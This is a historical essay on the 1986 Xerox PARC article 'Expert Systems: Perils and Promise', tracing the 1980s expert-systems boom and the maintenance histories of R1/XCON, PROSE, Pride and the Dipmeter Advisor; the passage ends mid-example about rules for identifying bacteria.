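# "Expert Systems: Perils and Promise": the 1986 Xerox PARC assessment and how its warnings held up

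## The 1986 article and the claims it answered

*Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* is an article about what it took to build a working expert system, a program that solves problems in a narrow field using explicitly represented specialist knowledge. Daniel Bobrow, Sanjay Mittal and Mark Stefik, computer scientists at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), published it in September 1986 in Communications of the ACM, the journal of the Association for Computing Machinery (volume 29, number 9, pages 880 to 894), in the "Computing Practices" section. Companies and governments were then spending heavily on expert systems, and the three opened by complaining of "unrealistic expectations about the state of the art".

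"Expert Systems: Perils and Promise" concluded that expert systems were "neither the answer to all questions nor the answer to none". A team could build one if the problem was valuable enough to justify the considerable cost, bounded enough that the program needed only a limited stock of knowledge, routine enough that experts met it often, and knowledge intensive, meaning that experts solved it mainly by knowing a great deal. The team also needed articulate, patient and committed experts, suitable hardware and software, and managers willing to pay for turning a demonstration into something people used every day.

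### How an expert system works

The knowledge base holds the program's specialist knowledge, usually as IF-THEN rules. When a rule's conditions hold, the program carries out its actions. A payroll rule might be, "IF the employee supports a child, THEN subtract the child allowance from taxable pay." A separate part, the inference engine, applies the rules to a particular case by comparing their conditions with the known facts. It carries out a rule that fits, adds the result to the facts and repeats the comparison, since the new fact may satisfy another rule. Some engines work backwards, from a possible conclusion to the rules and facts that would support it.

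A knowledge engineer interviews experts, designs a way to represent what they know, and writes candidate rules. The engineer then runs the program on test cases, which are real problems with known acceptable solutions. When an answer is wrong, the engineer traces the chain of rules back to the faulty step and asks the expert what should have happened there. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor most closely associated with the method, claimed that the system would soon work as well as the expert, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in Communications of the ACM.

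Every program contains knowledge in some sense, so Bobrow and colleagues used payroll to show what makes a system knowledge-based. An ordinary payroll program embodies a good deal of accounting and tax law, but its programmers have fixed in advance how the program uses it. If an employee asked how much less tax she would pay with two more deductions, somebody would have to recode the program to answer. A knowledge-based version would state the tax provisions separately from any one use of them, so it could answer her question from the same knowledge. Bobrow and colleagues conceded that the line between explicit and implicit knowledge is blurry. They reserved the term "knowledge-based" for systems with an explicit knowledge base and some flexibility in using it, which excluded even a very clever compiler if it was written in the conventional way.

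### Low, middle and high roads

Bobrow and colleagues described three approaches to how much a system should make explicit, using labels from a 1984 essay by John Seely Brown.

The low road is direct programming, usually in Lisp, a language designed for manipulating symbols. It suits work where speed matters most and the body of knowledge is small and seldom changes. Dendral, one of the earliest expert systems, used this approach. It generated hypotheses about a chemical compound's structure and tested them against spectroscopic data. The search had to be efficient because the number of possible structures is enormous, and the knowledge needed to read spectra was stable enough for the builders to write it directly into procedures.

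A high-road system, at the other extreme, has fairly complete knowledge of a subject, including its underlying principles, and can use that knowledge for more than one purpose. Sophie reasoned this way about physical devices. For many classes of device, it could predict the states the device would pass through for a given set of inputs. When the real output differed from the prediction, Sophie used the same knowledge to suggest which parts had broken. But reasoning from first principles takes many small steps. "Expert Systems: Perils and Promise" judged such systems usually too slow for large practical problems, and in 1986 only researchers used them.

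"Expert Systems: Perils and Promise" uses Mycin, a Stanford program that diagnosed infections and prescribed treatment, as its example of the middle road. Mycin's knowledge was explicit but served only one task. Its rules linked symptoms to diseases, but it had no model of the body, of how a disease produces symptoms or of why a treatment helps. Specialists called such a system shallow because most of its chains of reasoning were short.

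Bobrow and colleagues recommended the middle road for most applications, largely by ruling out the alternatives. Reasoning from first principles was too slow. Direct programming was fast, but it buried the knowledge in procedures, where it was hard to change. Explicit rules for a single task avoided both problems, and people could inspect and reorganise them. Bobrow and colleagues also noted that such rules often omit the limits of the knowledge they contain. A shallow system may therefore give no sign that a case lies outside its competence.

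### What the boom promised

Feigenbaum's group had built both Dendral and Mycin, and he was the field's most effective advocate. He held that a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly capable professional. This appealed to businesses because a package of rules would replace people who were scarce and expensive. He also made expert systems a matter of national rivalry. In 1981, Japan had announced its Fifth Generation Project, a government-backed effort to build a new kind of computer around AI techniques. Two years later, in *The Fifth Generation*, written with Pamela McCorduck, Feigenbaum called for "a national plan of action", modeled on the space shuttle program, to keep the United States ahead. According to Communications of the ACM, he co-founded three companies in the field.

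In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress that it would have direct military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case. Its planners assumed that existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Commercial analysts were just as optimistic. Tim Johnson, of the London firm Ovum, expected expert systems to drive the computer industry's growth as high-level languages, disk storage and the personal computer had.

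Market forecasts reflected this optimism. In *IRD Report*, Ken Laws (1983) relayed to an online discussion group a prediction by the research firm International Resource Development that revenue from all AI hardware, software and services would rise from $70 million in 1983 to $8 billion within ten years. Ten years later, the world market was about $900 million, according to the *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, or roughly a ninth of the forecast. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, also reported that a predicted $4 billion market proved smaller by an order of magnitude.

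Some forecasts were more accurate. INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) projected growth from $115 million in 1985 to $885 million in 1990. If INPUT and the later government assessment counted roughly the same goods, which is uncertain, the projection was only a few years early. Sales in 1985 were small compared with investment, which Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, says was typically estimated at around $1 billion that year.

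### The article was not alone

INPUT itself listed reasons for doubt. Customers were confused about what AI was, there were too few knowledge engineers, and software for a handful of users could cost $80,000, plus $30,000 for a workstation to run it. In a companion report, INPUT (1985) recalled Ada Lovelace's remark that people first overrate and then undervalue a new development, and was certain that expert systems would go through the same cycle.

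Researchers had already raised the alarm at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where a panel discussed whether expectations had run too far ahead. *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, is the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale spoke of "deep unease" among people with more than about four years in the field. He described a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapses, every startup fails, funding vanishes and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said some already called this scenario the "AI Winter", but he thought it unlikely. Roger Schank, also of Yale, admitted that he did not much believe in expert systems. He worried about large companies that were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. He feared that those groups would disappoint and that their companies' presidents would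 complain to senior officials in Washington.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took a calmer view. He had led the development of R1 (later XCON), which configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and was the field's best-known commercial success. He argued that customers with false hopes would become better informed and would keep paying as long as a reasonable share of systems proved useful. When someone in the audience asked which systems other than R1 were working successfully, McDermott named only three outside DEC: ACE, CATS1 and the Drilling Advisor. He said he did not know how far their owners relied on them or how much money they saved. He could speak with more confidence only about a few newer systems at DEC.

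Business readers had also been given reasons for caution. Chang, Melamud and Seabrook (1983) wrote *Expert Systems* for the Butler Cox Foundation, a London research service for large organisations. They listed 41 systems and found that only R1 had had a genuine commercial impact. They estimated that a typical system cost perhaps a million dollars or more, and expected that correcting and extending a large knowledge base once the system was in use would be as hard as building it. They had consulted Stefik and John McDermott, among other specialists, so their report was partly an earlier expression of the same caution. Stefik also published an assessment of Strategic Computing in *Communications of the ACM* in 1985. In his retrospective, *From Early Knowledge Systems to Distributed Intelligence*, he recalls that the field's possibilities attracted him and that he worried people had too simple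 an idea of its limits.

Doubt about expert systems was therefore not new by September 1986. Bobrow and colleagues added detail from inside particular projects, such as how many person-years a system had taken and what its builders had to redo.

### Whether it tempered the boom

Butler Cox returned to the subject a year after the article appeared, with research led by Charles Chang, one of the consultants behind the wary report of 1983. Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987) concluded that the technology was ready for exploitation and that a "window of opportunity" had opened for companies wanting an advantage over competitors. The change had some basis, since some tools that had cost tens of thousands of dollars now had rivals at a few hundred or a few thousand, and the researchers had examined or heard of more than 200 practical applications. But of the 104 member organisations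 that answered a questionnaire, only 13 per cent had a system in operation, while 62 per cent were still at the pilot, experimental or development stage. The consultants conceded that few systems yet brought substantial business benefits. The PARC article is not in their bibliography, which lists the publications that had considerably influenced their thinking. The omission proves little, especially as the research took place within a year of the article's publication, but the article's advice was meant for exactly this kind of reader.

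Feigenbaum had not moderated his claims. In 1988 he, McCorduck and H. Penny Nii published *The Rise of the Expert Company*, a collection of corporate success stories. Shortly before it came out, he told *Time* for its article "Putting Knowledge to Work" that productivity had risen more than tenfold with each of the systems they had examined. The Los Angeles Times reviewer (1988) wrote that the book left "little doubt" that AI was dramatically changing how some major corporations worked. One of its prominent examples was the chemical company Du Pont, whose systems typically took one person about a month to build and saved $100,000 a year each.

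The Du Pont figures are hard to compare with the PARC article because they describe many small systems, while Bobrow and colleagues were writing about large ones, which they said took years and tens of worker-years to build. A survey that d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins originally prepared for the Alvey Directorate, which ran a British government programme of computing research, also found that systems in operation were relatively simple in form and scope. A manager who read both the article and the book could reasonably have concluded that the article's warnings did not apply to their own projects.

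Trimble (1989), in a review of *The Rise of the Expert Company*, complained that the book was anecdotal and had nothing on what makes a system succeed outside the laboratory. He tentatively suggested starting from a problem rather than a technique, working out costs and benefits beforehand, finding an executive with the authority to spend, and accepting a solution other than an expert system if it does the job. He presented this advice as something the field still lacked, but Bobrow and colleagues had published much the same advice three years earlier.

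The market did decline. Jeffcoate (1988), an analyst at Ovum, described a "terrible period in 1987–88" in which the leading American software ventures lost money and cut staff. The timing is not evidence that the article influenced the market. New Scientist ran the headline "Expert systems: the bubble bursts" in December 1986, only three months after the article was published, and companies had their own disappointing projects to learn from. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik's corrective was sound in many respects, but there is little evidence that it changed what anyone bought, funded or cancelled.

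Senator suspects that the 1986 article did harm. He reads it and a similar article from 1985 as implying that qualified AI scientists were scarce and could choose projects from many would-be sponsors. He thinks this attitude probably put off later sponsors, though he gives no example. His reading has some basis, since much of the 1986 article is about which requests to turn down, but the reason it gives for refusing them is that the projects would fail.

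### The article as evidence

Bobrow and colleagues introduced their main cases, R1/XCON, Pride and the Dipmeter Advisor, as "three successful projects". That description fits some of them better than others. DEC was using R1/XCON on nearly all its orders for one line of computers. Pride, which helped Xerox engineers design the paper-handling parts of copiers, had done well on past and current design problems, but Bobrow and colleagues did not expect it to enter operational use until sometime in 1986. They described the design and screen display of the Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted measurements from oil wells for the oilfield services company Schlumberger, at length, but gave no figure for its use or savings.

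Choosing successes also makes it impossible to tell which of the projects' shared features mattered, because failed projects may have had committed experts and good test cases too. The one abandoned system in the article, Darn, stopped being useful when Xerox replaced the disk unit it was meant to diagnose. The article also mentions, but does not name, projects that ended abruptly once somebody added up the cost of maintenance. Those cases would have tested its advice best.

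Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik also had ties to the systems they assessed. Mittal had co-written the technical papers on Pride, and all three worked for Xerox, which had a commercial interest in the technology. Schlumberger had rebuilt the Dipmeter Advisor on a Xerox 1100, a personal computer running Interlisp-D, Xerox's version of Lisp. Pride's design knowledge was written in Loops, a Xerox programming system whose manual Bobrow and Stefik had produced. DEC had rewritten the language underlying R1 because the Lisp version ran too slowly, and Bobrow and colleagues remarked that the "high-performance, low-cost, personal Lisp machines" of 1986 might have made the rewriting unnecessary. Xerox sold such machines, which general-purpose workstations soon overtook.

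Their warnings deserve more trust than their praise of the equipment. A company that sells tools for building expert systems gains nothing when its researchers publish that vendors overstate the power of such tools, that large systems take tens of worker-years, and that maintenance costs are substantial.

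## R1/XCON: what it cost to keep a successful system current

DEC let customers choose from so many options with each processor that most of the computers it shipped were one of a kind. Before assembly, technical editors at DEC's plants had to check by hand that the parts on an order would work together, add whatever the customer had left out, and decide where everything went in the cabinets. R1 took over this work. It turned a purchase order into a corrected list of parts, with diagrams showing the position and connections of the 90 or so components in a typical VAX-11 computer.

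DEC had already tried three times to automate the job with conventional programs. Bobrow and colleagues blamed the failures at least partly on programming methods that left the configuration knowledge implicit, so programmers struggled to see how the pieces interacted or to change them as they learned more. John McDermott, who led the R1 project, observed in *The Formative Years* (1981) that experts seemed to recognise what a program needed to know only when they saw it make a mistake. Developers therefore had to build a configurator through repeated correction, which was hard to do with conventional programs.

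The choice of machine helped too. The team began with the VAX-11/780, which had about 400 possible components. McDermott thought DEC would probably never have adopted R1 if the team had started with the older PDP-11 line, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints on combining them.

### How one rule worked

One of R1's rules covers circuit boards for the Unibus, the shared connection between a DEC processor and its peripheral equipment. These boards plug into slots on backplanes, which sit in boxes inside the cabinet. The rule has eight conditions. R1 must be working on the subtask of putting Unibus boards into backplanes, and it must have picked the next board to place. That board must be a multiplexer terminal interface, which connects several terminals to the computer, and R1 must not yet have assigned it any panel space for its connections. R1 must have a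 record of how many slots the board needs and of what type, and a suitable backplane must have that many free. R1 must also have a record of the load already on that backplane and the backplane's position in the box.

When all eight conditions hold, R1 switches to the subtask of verifying that there is panel space for a multiplexer. The rule makes R1 check this requirement at the point where an experienced editor would think of it, but does not place anything itself.

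R1 was written in OPS, a rule language from Carnegie Mellon. If two rules fitted the current state of the configuration and one had all the other's conditions plus more, OPS chose the more specific rule. An engineer could therefore handle an exception by adding a rule with extra conditions and leaving the general rule alone. This made R1 easy to extend, but it also made a rule's effect depend on which other rules existed, which a maintainer could not see by reading the rule itself.

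### The first two years

DEC would not pay for the project at first, so Carnegie Mellon built a demonstration at its own expense in about three person-months. It had roughly 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September 1979, R1 had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

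Six experts then examined R1's output for the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. R1 made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of them concerned details finer than the human editors normally worked out. The team corrected the errors after each batch of ten orders, so R1 improved during the test. DEC began using it regularly in January 1980, and people there expected that it would soon configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly.

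Instead, between May and December 1980 the plants sent in problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. An engineer, Vaidis Mongirdas, read each report and assigned it to one of five classes:

- **Wrong component data.** The staff who collected component descriptions corrected the database.
- **Wrong configuration knowledge.** The programmers who maintained the rules changed the faulty ones.
- **Missing configuration knowledge.** The same programmers wrote new rules.
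- **Wrong input.** The staff responsible for fitting R1 into DEC's procedures dealt with errors in the order data.
- **No real problem.** The same staff dealt with people who had misunderstood a correct configuration.

McDermott reported that the five classes were about equally common. If each report concerned one order, R1's own data or rules were therefore at fault in about 24 per cent of orders. He said this was because R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the orders customers could place, so 50 test orders had not exposed most of the gaps.

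The Carnegie Mellon team had meanwhile rewritten R1 in a newer version of OPS. The work took four person-months and cut the program to about 500 rules, although it could do slightly more than before. Some of the saving came from the new language, but the team eliminated about 150 rules by removing redundancy, finding generalisations and simplifying R1's methods. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece is unavoidable in a field like R1's but tends to leave a convoluted knowledge base. He expected R1 to need more than one rewrite.

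By December 1980 R1 had grown again, to about 850 rules. Only about 100 of the 350 new rules supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 gave R1 abilities that its designers had not originally provided. About 50 of these made R1 configure incomplete orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without them. McDermott had thought that completing such orders was one of R1's main purposes, but a plant manager complained because the plant wanted to assemble the parts it could while it asked the customer about the rest. Another 100 rules handled customers' special requirements, and 100 more arranged the cabinets in a room of a given shape.

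### Half the growth came from new demands

Bobrow and colleagues wrote that DEC almost cancelled R1 three times because the word "expert" had led people to expect a finished expert and the prototype kept making mistakes. They compared R1 to a new employee, who also needs time to learn. McDermott's earlier account is less dramatic. He described widespread caution and thought a few determined opponents could have stopped the work, but he said R1 "never made any enemies".

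By 1986 DEC had put more than 50 person-years into the program, now called XCON. It had about 3,500 rules and configured over 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders, as well as the more complicated PDP-11 machines. Its configurations were more accurate than the editors' had been. This mattered because customers paid only once their machines were working, so a missing part delayed DEC's income.

The article also breaks down 2,500 rules that DEC and Carnegie Mellon had added to the original system. The rule counts below are calculated from its percentages.

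| Purpose of the added rules | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Major refinements of existing knowledge | just under 40% | just under 1,000 |
| Minor refinements to improve the output | 10% | 250 |
| New types of computer | 35% | 875 |
| A wider task, such as laying out cables and racks | 15% | 375 |

New types of computer and the wider task together account for half of the added rules, or about 1,250. DEC would have needed to write these rules even if R1 had configured every order perfectly in 1980, so maintaining an expert system involves much more than removing its original errors. The breakdown also understates the work, because it leaves out rules that engineers changed or deleted.

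Some of the article's figures conflict with each other or with McDermott's. Growth from 700 rules to 3,500 is an increase of 2,800, not the 2,500 the article gives. Bobrow and colleagues wrote that the first prototype, tested in early 1980, used a database of "some 4000 parts". McDermott put the database at 420 component descriptions in September 1979 and dated the first demonstration to April of that year. The 4,000 figure may contain an extra zero or describe a later database that included PDP-11 parts. McDermott is the better source for the early period, since he built the program and published his account in 1981, about two years after these events.

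### What maintenance cost DEC

Bobrow and colleagues reported that XCON was still expensive to maintain, although explicit rules were supposed to make its knowledge easy to manage. They had heard that XCON repaid its development cost every few months, so DEC could justify the expense. They warned that other projects ended abruptly when somebody assessed the cost of further development and maintenance too late.

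Polit, at DEC, had reached a similar view in *R1 And Beyond* (winter 1984–85), calling maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most members of DEC's first maintenance group were engineers with no expertise in AI, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over maintenance. XSEL, a companion program that helped sales staff choose parts, then needed its own maintainers because XCON's had no time to spare. DEC responded with a training programme that took about a year, with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

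The maintenance work grew with the system. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had reached 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but its maintainers were finding it increasingly hard to change. Bobrow and colleagues had been right about the maintenance burden, and if anything their article understated it.

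DEC responded by rewriting the system again, this time in RIME, a new rule language it had designed to make maintenance easier. DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so the project also devised ways to divide the rules into modules, which let each maintainer specialise in part of the product range. Soloway and colleagues assessed how much RIME might help while DEC was still writing the new version, so their paper does not show what the rewrite eventually saved.

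By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM. In 1980 it had planned a group of 12 for R1, including the manager. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Even if each of the 59 cost $200,000 a year, a generous assumption for the time, the total would have been under $12 million. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, gives a lower estimate of $25 million a year for XCON's savings, which would still have justified paying the staff. Both estimates are rough, but maintenance could have used up a large share of the savings and still left DEC well ahead.

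Few other companies were in that position. The rest had bought software to automate scarce expertise, then found that they had to hire experts to maintain it. Those experts were also in short supply, which had driven up their wages.

How XCON ended is unclear. The Communications of the ACM history follows it to 1989 and does not mention its retirement. Farquhar's *What happened to Digital Equipment Corporation?* recounts DEC's decline during the 1990s, and Compaq bought the company in 1998. XCON may have become too expensive to maintain, or it may have lost its purpose as DEC's products disappeared. Without a record of why it was retired, its end is not evidence for or against the 1986 warning.

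### How PROSE tried to avoid the problem

Engineers at AT&T studied XCON's difficulties before building PROSE, a configurator for telephone switching and transmission equipment. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues considered the effort of keeping XCON's rules current and consistent to be the system's most serious drawback. AT&T faced a similar problem because some of its products changed almost as fast as DEC's. The engineers could not control when those changes came, and a configurator that had not been updated could not produce valid orders for the new equipment.

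PROSE's knowledge base consists of descriptions of the equipment, written in a language called C-Classic. One rule concerns a seven-slot shelf that holds two kinds of circuit pack, one that carries telephone signals and one that monitors them. The rule limits the number of signal packs to seven minus the number of monitoring packs. If an engineer chooses two monitoring packs, C-Classic calculates that at most five signal packs will fit.

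R1's multiplexer rule specifies what the program should do next at one point in one task, whereas the PROSE rule states a fact about a shelf that is true whatever the program is doing. PROSE could therefore use the same knowledge to generate a configuration and to check one that a customer had drawn up. C-Classic also checked for contradictions whenever engineers loaded a revised knowledge base, much as a compiler checks a program for type errors. R1's maintainers had relied heavily on the assembly plants to find such mistakes.

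Soon after PROSE's first release in August 1990, AT&T made sweeping changes to the DACS IV-2000, the signal-routing equipment that PROSE configured first. The team put the changes into the knowledge base, and PROSE's separate interfaces for pricing, engineering and customer service could all use them at once.

This approach made each change easier and safer, but it did not reduce the number of changes. Product experts still could not easily update the knowledge base themselves, and tools for that purpose were only planned in 1993. Wright and colleagues claimed that their system was easier to maintain than XCON. The claim is plausible, but they were describing their own system, and they gave no figures for maintenance costs and did not measure the difference.

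Other builders of configurators also moved away from rules like R1's. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, traces a shift from rule-based systems to model-based ones, which describe the product separately from the steps for configuring it. In the *Proceedings of the IJCAI–09 Workshop on Configuration*, Stumptner and Albert (2009) write that the demands of configuration drove work in the 1990s on description logics and constraint satisfaction. Description logics are the family of languages to which C-Classic belongs. In constraint satisfaction, a program searches for a combination of choices that meets all the stated restrictions.

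### What happened to other expert systems

XCON was exceptionally valuable, so its survival into the late 1980s is a poor guide to how other expert systems fared. Gill's 1995 paper covered a broader group. He used a telephone survey to locate an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue, then gathered detailed information on each. About a third were still thriving, but most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned between 1987 and 1992.

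Gill found that these systems had generally met their technical and economic objectives. The most important causes of their difficulties appeared to be managerial: users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed.

These findings support the 1986 article's warning that a working system is not finished, and its advice to build a maintenance process into the organisation that will use the system. But its explanation of why systems fall out of use needs correcting. Bobrow and colleagues emphasised the expense, which suggests that a better estimate at the start would prevent many failures. However, a system can pay for itself and still fall out of use if the only two people who understand its rules take other jobs. DEC avoided this by continually training maintainers. That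 was expensive, but a company that had budgeted enough could still fail to find or keep the people.

The survey does not show that cost was unimportant, because a catalogue of commercial applications was unlikely to include projects that companies cancelled at the prototype stage, when somebody first added up the cost of maintenance. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10years*, also cite Millett and Powell (1996), who studied one company and named insufficient resources for maintenance, financial constraints and poor project control among the main causes of failure.

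Nurminen and colleagues had worked on eight expert systems at Nokia, and their cases include both outcomes. Nokia used DXCON, a configurator for telephone exchanges, for several hundred deliveries during the 1990s. Some operations took about half an hour, but Nokia stopped using it because the fixed-exchange business had become less important, so cheaper maintenance would not have changed the decision.

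The history of RFT, a Nokia program for designing radio circuits, matched the 1986 warning more closely. Its builders wanted to collect design rules from experienced engineers for less experienced ones to use. They produced a prototype fairly easily, but then had trouble updating and maintaining the rules, and the complete system never reached many users. In 2002, engineers were still using its graphical interface for drawing circuits, along with a separate circuit simulator.

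## Pride and the Dipmeter Advisor: getting knowledge out of experts

Xerox built Pride to give design engineers the knowledge of specialists, and Nokia built RFT for much the same reason. Pride helped engineers design paper transports, the assemblies of rollers or belts that carry a sheet through a copier. PARC and Xerox's copier business began the project in early 1984 and had a prototype a year later. Managers had noticed that design engineers often did not use what the company's engineering research division knew. The engineers also lacked ready access to techniques for analysing their designs, even when researchers had already published the techniques or written programs to apply them.

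Bobrow and colleagues called Pride a designer's assistant because they expected that an engineer would always have to supply something its knowledge base lacked. Its knowledge was organized as a general plan for designing a transport, made up of goals, methods, calculations and constraints. A goal is a part of the job, such as designing the paper path. A method is a way of making one decision. For example, a drive roll is typically 25 mm wide and can be made wider in steps of 1 mm. Calculations derive some values from others, and constraints check the results.

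One of Pride's constraints concerns a pair of rollers that grip the paper between them. A motor turns one roller, the driver, and the other, the idler, turns freely against it. If the idler is more than 50 mm wide, it must also be more than 1.2 times as wide as the driver. A design with a 55 mm idler and a 50 mm driver therefore fails, because the idler would have to be wider than 60 mm.

The constraint includes advice on what to try next. One option is an idler wider than 60 mm. If Xerox has no roller of that size or it would rub against another part, Pride can try a narrower driver. A 46 mm driver still fails because 1.2 × 46 is 55.2, but a 45 mm driver passes because 1.2 × 45 is 54. If none of the advice leads to an acceptable design, Pride prompts the engineer for guidance.

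A person could do this arithmetic in seconds. The hard part of designing a transport is keeping track of many such checks at once, along with the alternatives and how one decision affects another. In one test, Pride found flaws in an engineer's design, helped locate their source and proposed a new design without them.

### A design document before any code

No single engineer at Xerox knew everything Pride needed. Some specialised in pinch rolls and others in belts or vacuum transports. Some could produce a plausible design but not work out whether it would meet its requirements, while others mainly analysed colleagues' designs. The project therefore had two consulting experts throughout, one in designing paper transports and one in analysing and simulating mechanical systems.

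The knowledge engineers studied how a group of experts solved problems and wrote down what they learned in a "design knowledge document". It described the stages of a design, how each depended on the others, and the rules, procedures and constraints that applied. Before anyone wrote code, the document had grown to over 20 closely typed pages, with more than 100 pages of appendixes containing mathematical analyses, charts and tables.

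The experts read the document and corrected errors and omissions. The knowledge engineers then tried to solve new design problems by following it strictly. An experienced designer may fill a gap in written instructions without noticing, but someone who follows only the instructions will get stuck. The exercise brought out knowledge the experts had been using without stating.

Dym and Brey (2001), in *Languages for Engineering Design*, call Pride a successful expert system used in design, but Clive Dym had himself worked on Pride during a sabbatical at PARC. Their description also doesn't show how many engineers relied on the system or for how long. Pride is better evidence about how to gather knowledge than about what the system was worth to Xerox.

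### The Dipmeter Advisor and its one expert

According to Smith, Schoen and Tenenbaum's *Early AI Applications at Schlumberger*, the company chose its problem at a 1978 meeting with AI researchers. The participants rejected machine learning because they had too little data, the field was immature and computers were too limited. They settled on an expert system to interpret readings from the dipmeter, an instrument that Schlumberger's crews lowered into oil wells.

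A dipmeter measures how well the rock conducts electricity in several directions around the borehole. A tilted layer of rock crosses the borehole at slightly different depths on different sides, and analysts can use these differences to estimate how steeply the layer slopes and in which direction. The way the slope changes with depth helps a skilled interpreter recognise features such as faults and buried river channels, and suggest where to drill next.

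One of the Dipmeter Advisor's rules applies to sand in a marine zone where a river delta dominated the continental shelf. If the slope of the layers within the sand decreases with depth while its direction stays the same, the program infers a distributary fan, which is a body of sediment that the delta's branching channels spread out. It takes the fan's top and bottom from those of the pattern, and the direction of flow from the direction of the slope. The program worked in eleven phases, and the human interpreter could change or delete its conclusions after each one.

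The rules came from one man, J. A. Gilreath, a Schlumberger interpreter in New Orleans with a strong reputation for finding oil. According to Smith's *On the Development of Commercial Expert Systems*, the team spent 12 to 18 months acquiring his knowledge and about four months building a prototype, which it finished in December 1980. The prototype had about 30 rules but could not detect some of the patterns they referred to. On the first test well, it took 18 minutes just to find the zones of constant slope and work out the overall tilt.

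Before the 1983 rewrite for the Xerox 1100, the team moved most of the program to a VAX. Schlumberger's staff shared that machine and often overloaded it, so a single case could take several hours. Only the Xerox version was fast and robust enough for an engineering group to test outside the research laboratory.

Late in the project the team discovered that Gilreath worked very differently from several other interpreters. Bobrow and colleagues treated this as a reason to observe several experts early. Smith's 1984 account suggests a further problem. When interpreters from around the world worked on unfamiliar examples, they all supplemented their rules by reasoning from the underlying geology and geometry. The team had seen little sign of this in Gilreath, whose experience was so broad that it was hard to find an example he did not recognise. His rules may have been a good record of how he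 handled familiar wells, but the program had no geological model to use for unfamiliar ones. A second expert with similar habits and experience would not have revealed this gap unless the team had also looked for harder cases.

Smith also thought the team spent too long gathering knowledge before it began to build. It met Gilreath infrequently, some members came to overestimate their own expertise, and without a working program the team could not show whether it had understood him. The Pride team wrote more than 120 pages before any code, but it tested the document by hand on new problems, so its advice does not necessarily contradict Smith's. On this evidence, early testing against real cases matters more than whether the knowledge is on paper or in a program.

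### The largest part was the interface

The Dipmeter Advisor's users were used to long paper charts, which they pinned to their office walls. The program reproduced the charts on screen and let users scroll through them, at a speed that Schlumberger put at 57 miles an hour. Smith gives this breakdown of the code:

| Part of the program | Share of the code |
|---|---|
| User interface | 42% |
| Knowledge base | 22% |
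| Support environment | 15% |
| Detecting patterns in the signals | 13% |
| Inference engine | 8% |

The knowledge base and inference engine, the parts that made this an expert system, therefore made up only 30 per cent of the code. Bobrow and colleagues knew of other systems with similar proportions. In Pride, for example, a third to a half of the code was for the user interface, which included an on-screen version of the report that engineers normally wrote at the end of a design.

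Smith cautioned that code size is not a direct measure of effort, but in this case the two roughly matched. Smith and colleagues later estimated that about half the coding effort had gone into interactive graphics. Schlumberger's researchers also had to write networking software before the Xerox machines could exchange data with the company's VAX computers. A manager who budgeted only for interviewing experts and writing rules would have missed most of the programming. Teknowledge, which built expert systems for customers, used to claim on the last slide of its presentations that knowledge engineering was more than software engineering. By 1986 it had added "(But not much more.)" to the slide.

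The interface also proved more durable than the rules. Schlumberger put the Dipmeter Advisor into commercial use in 1984 and eventually sold interpretations at 50 cents per foot of well. Some clients valued the scrolling charts more than anything else in the system. More advanced instruments later replaced the dipmeter, so Gilreath's rules were no longer needed, but Schlumberger kept using the ideas behind the graphics. It also built the pattern-detection methods into software for checking the quality of its measurements. An extended version of the program's architecture led to GeoFrame, an oil reservoir modelling system that lasted about two decades. Its developers replaced the earlier knowledge bases with conventional databases, which were easier to maintain.

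### Four rules about expert knowledge

Bobrow and colleagues offered four rules of thumb about expert knowledge: it is expensive, it is usually not in textbooks, developers have to acquire it incrementally and test it, and it is sometimes spread among several people.

The expense came partly from the experts' time, since an organisation's best experts are usually the people it can least spare. Caduceus, a program for medical diagnosis, depended on one of the leading internal medicine specialists in the United States, who also had his top students gather knowledge for it. Smith (1985), in *Knowledge-Based Systems*, a course for industry, estimated that a prototype took one to two person-years from a knowledge engineer and half a person-year from a specialist. Full development took another two to five person-years of knowledge engineering and half of the specialist's time, plus the software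 engineering needed to put the system into use.

Textbooks could not replace the experts because they presented idealised problems and left out the practical details and rules of thumb that experts took for granted. Chemistry books, for instance, gave Dendral's builders examples of interpreting spectra but no systematic way to list the possible molecules. Writing this knowledge down could be useful in itself. Smith told Bobrow and colleagues that one of the most useful products of the Dipmeter Advisor project was a document setting out the rules with figures and justifications. The project also prompted Schlumberger to re-examine how its interpreters worked.

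Smith's course shows why developers have to keep testing what they acquire. He called it a myth that "you just add more rules", and gave an example about identifying bacteria. A program has three rules:

- If the organism is Pseudomonas, it is not E. coli.
- If the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory stain), it is E. coli or Bacteroides.
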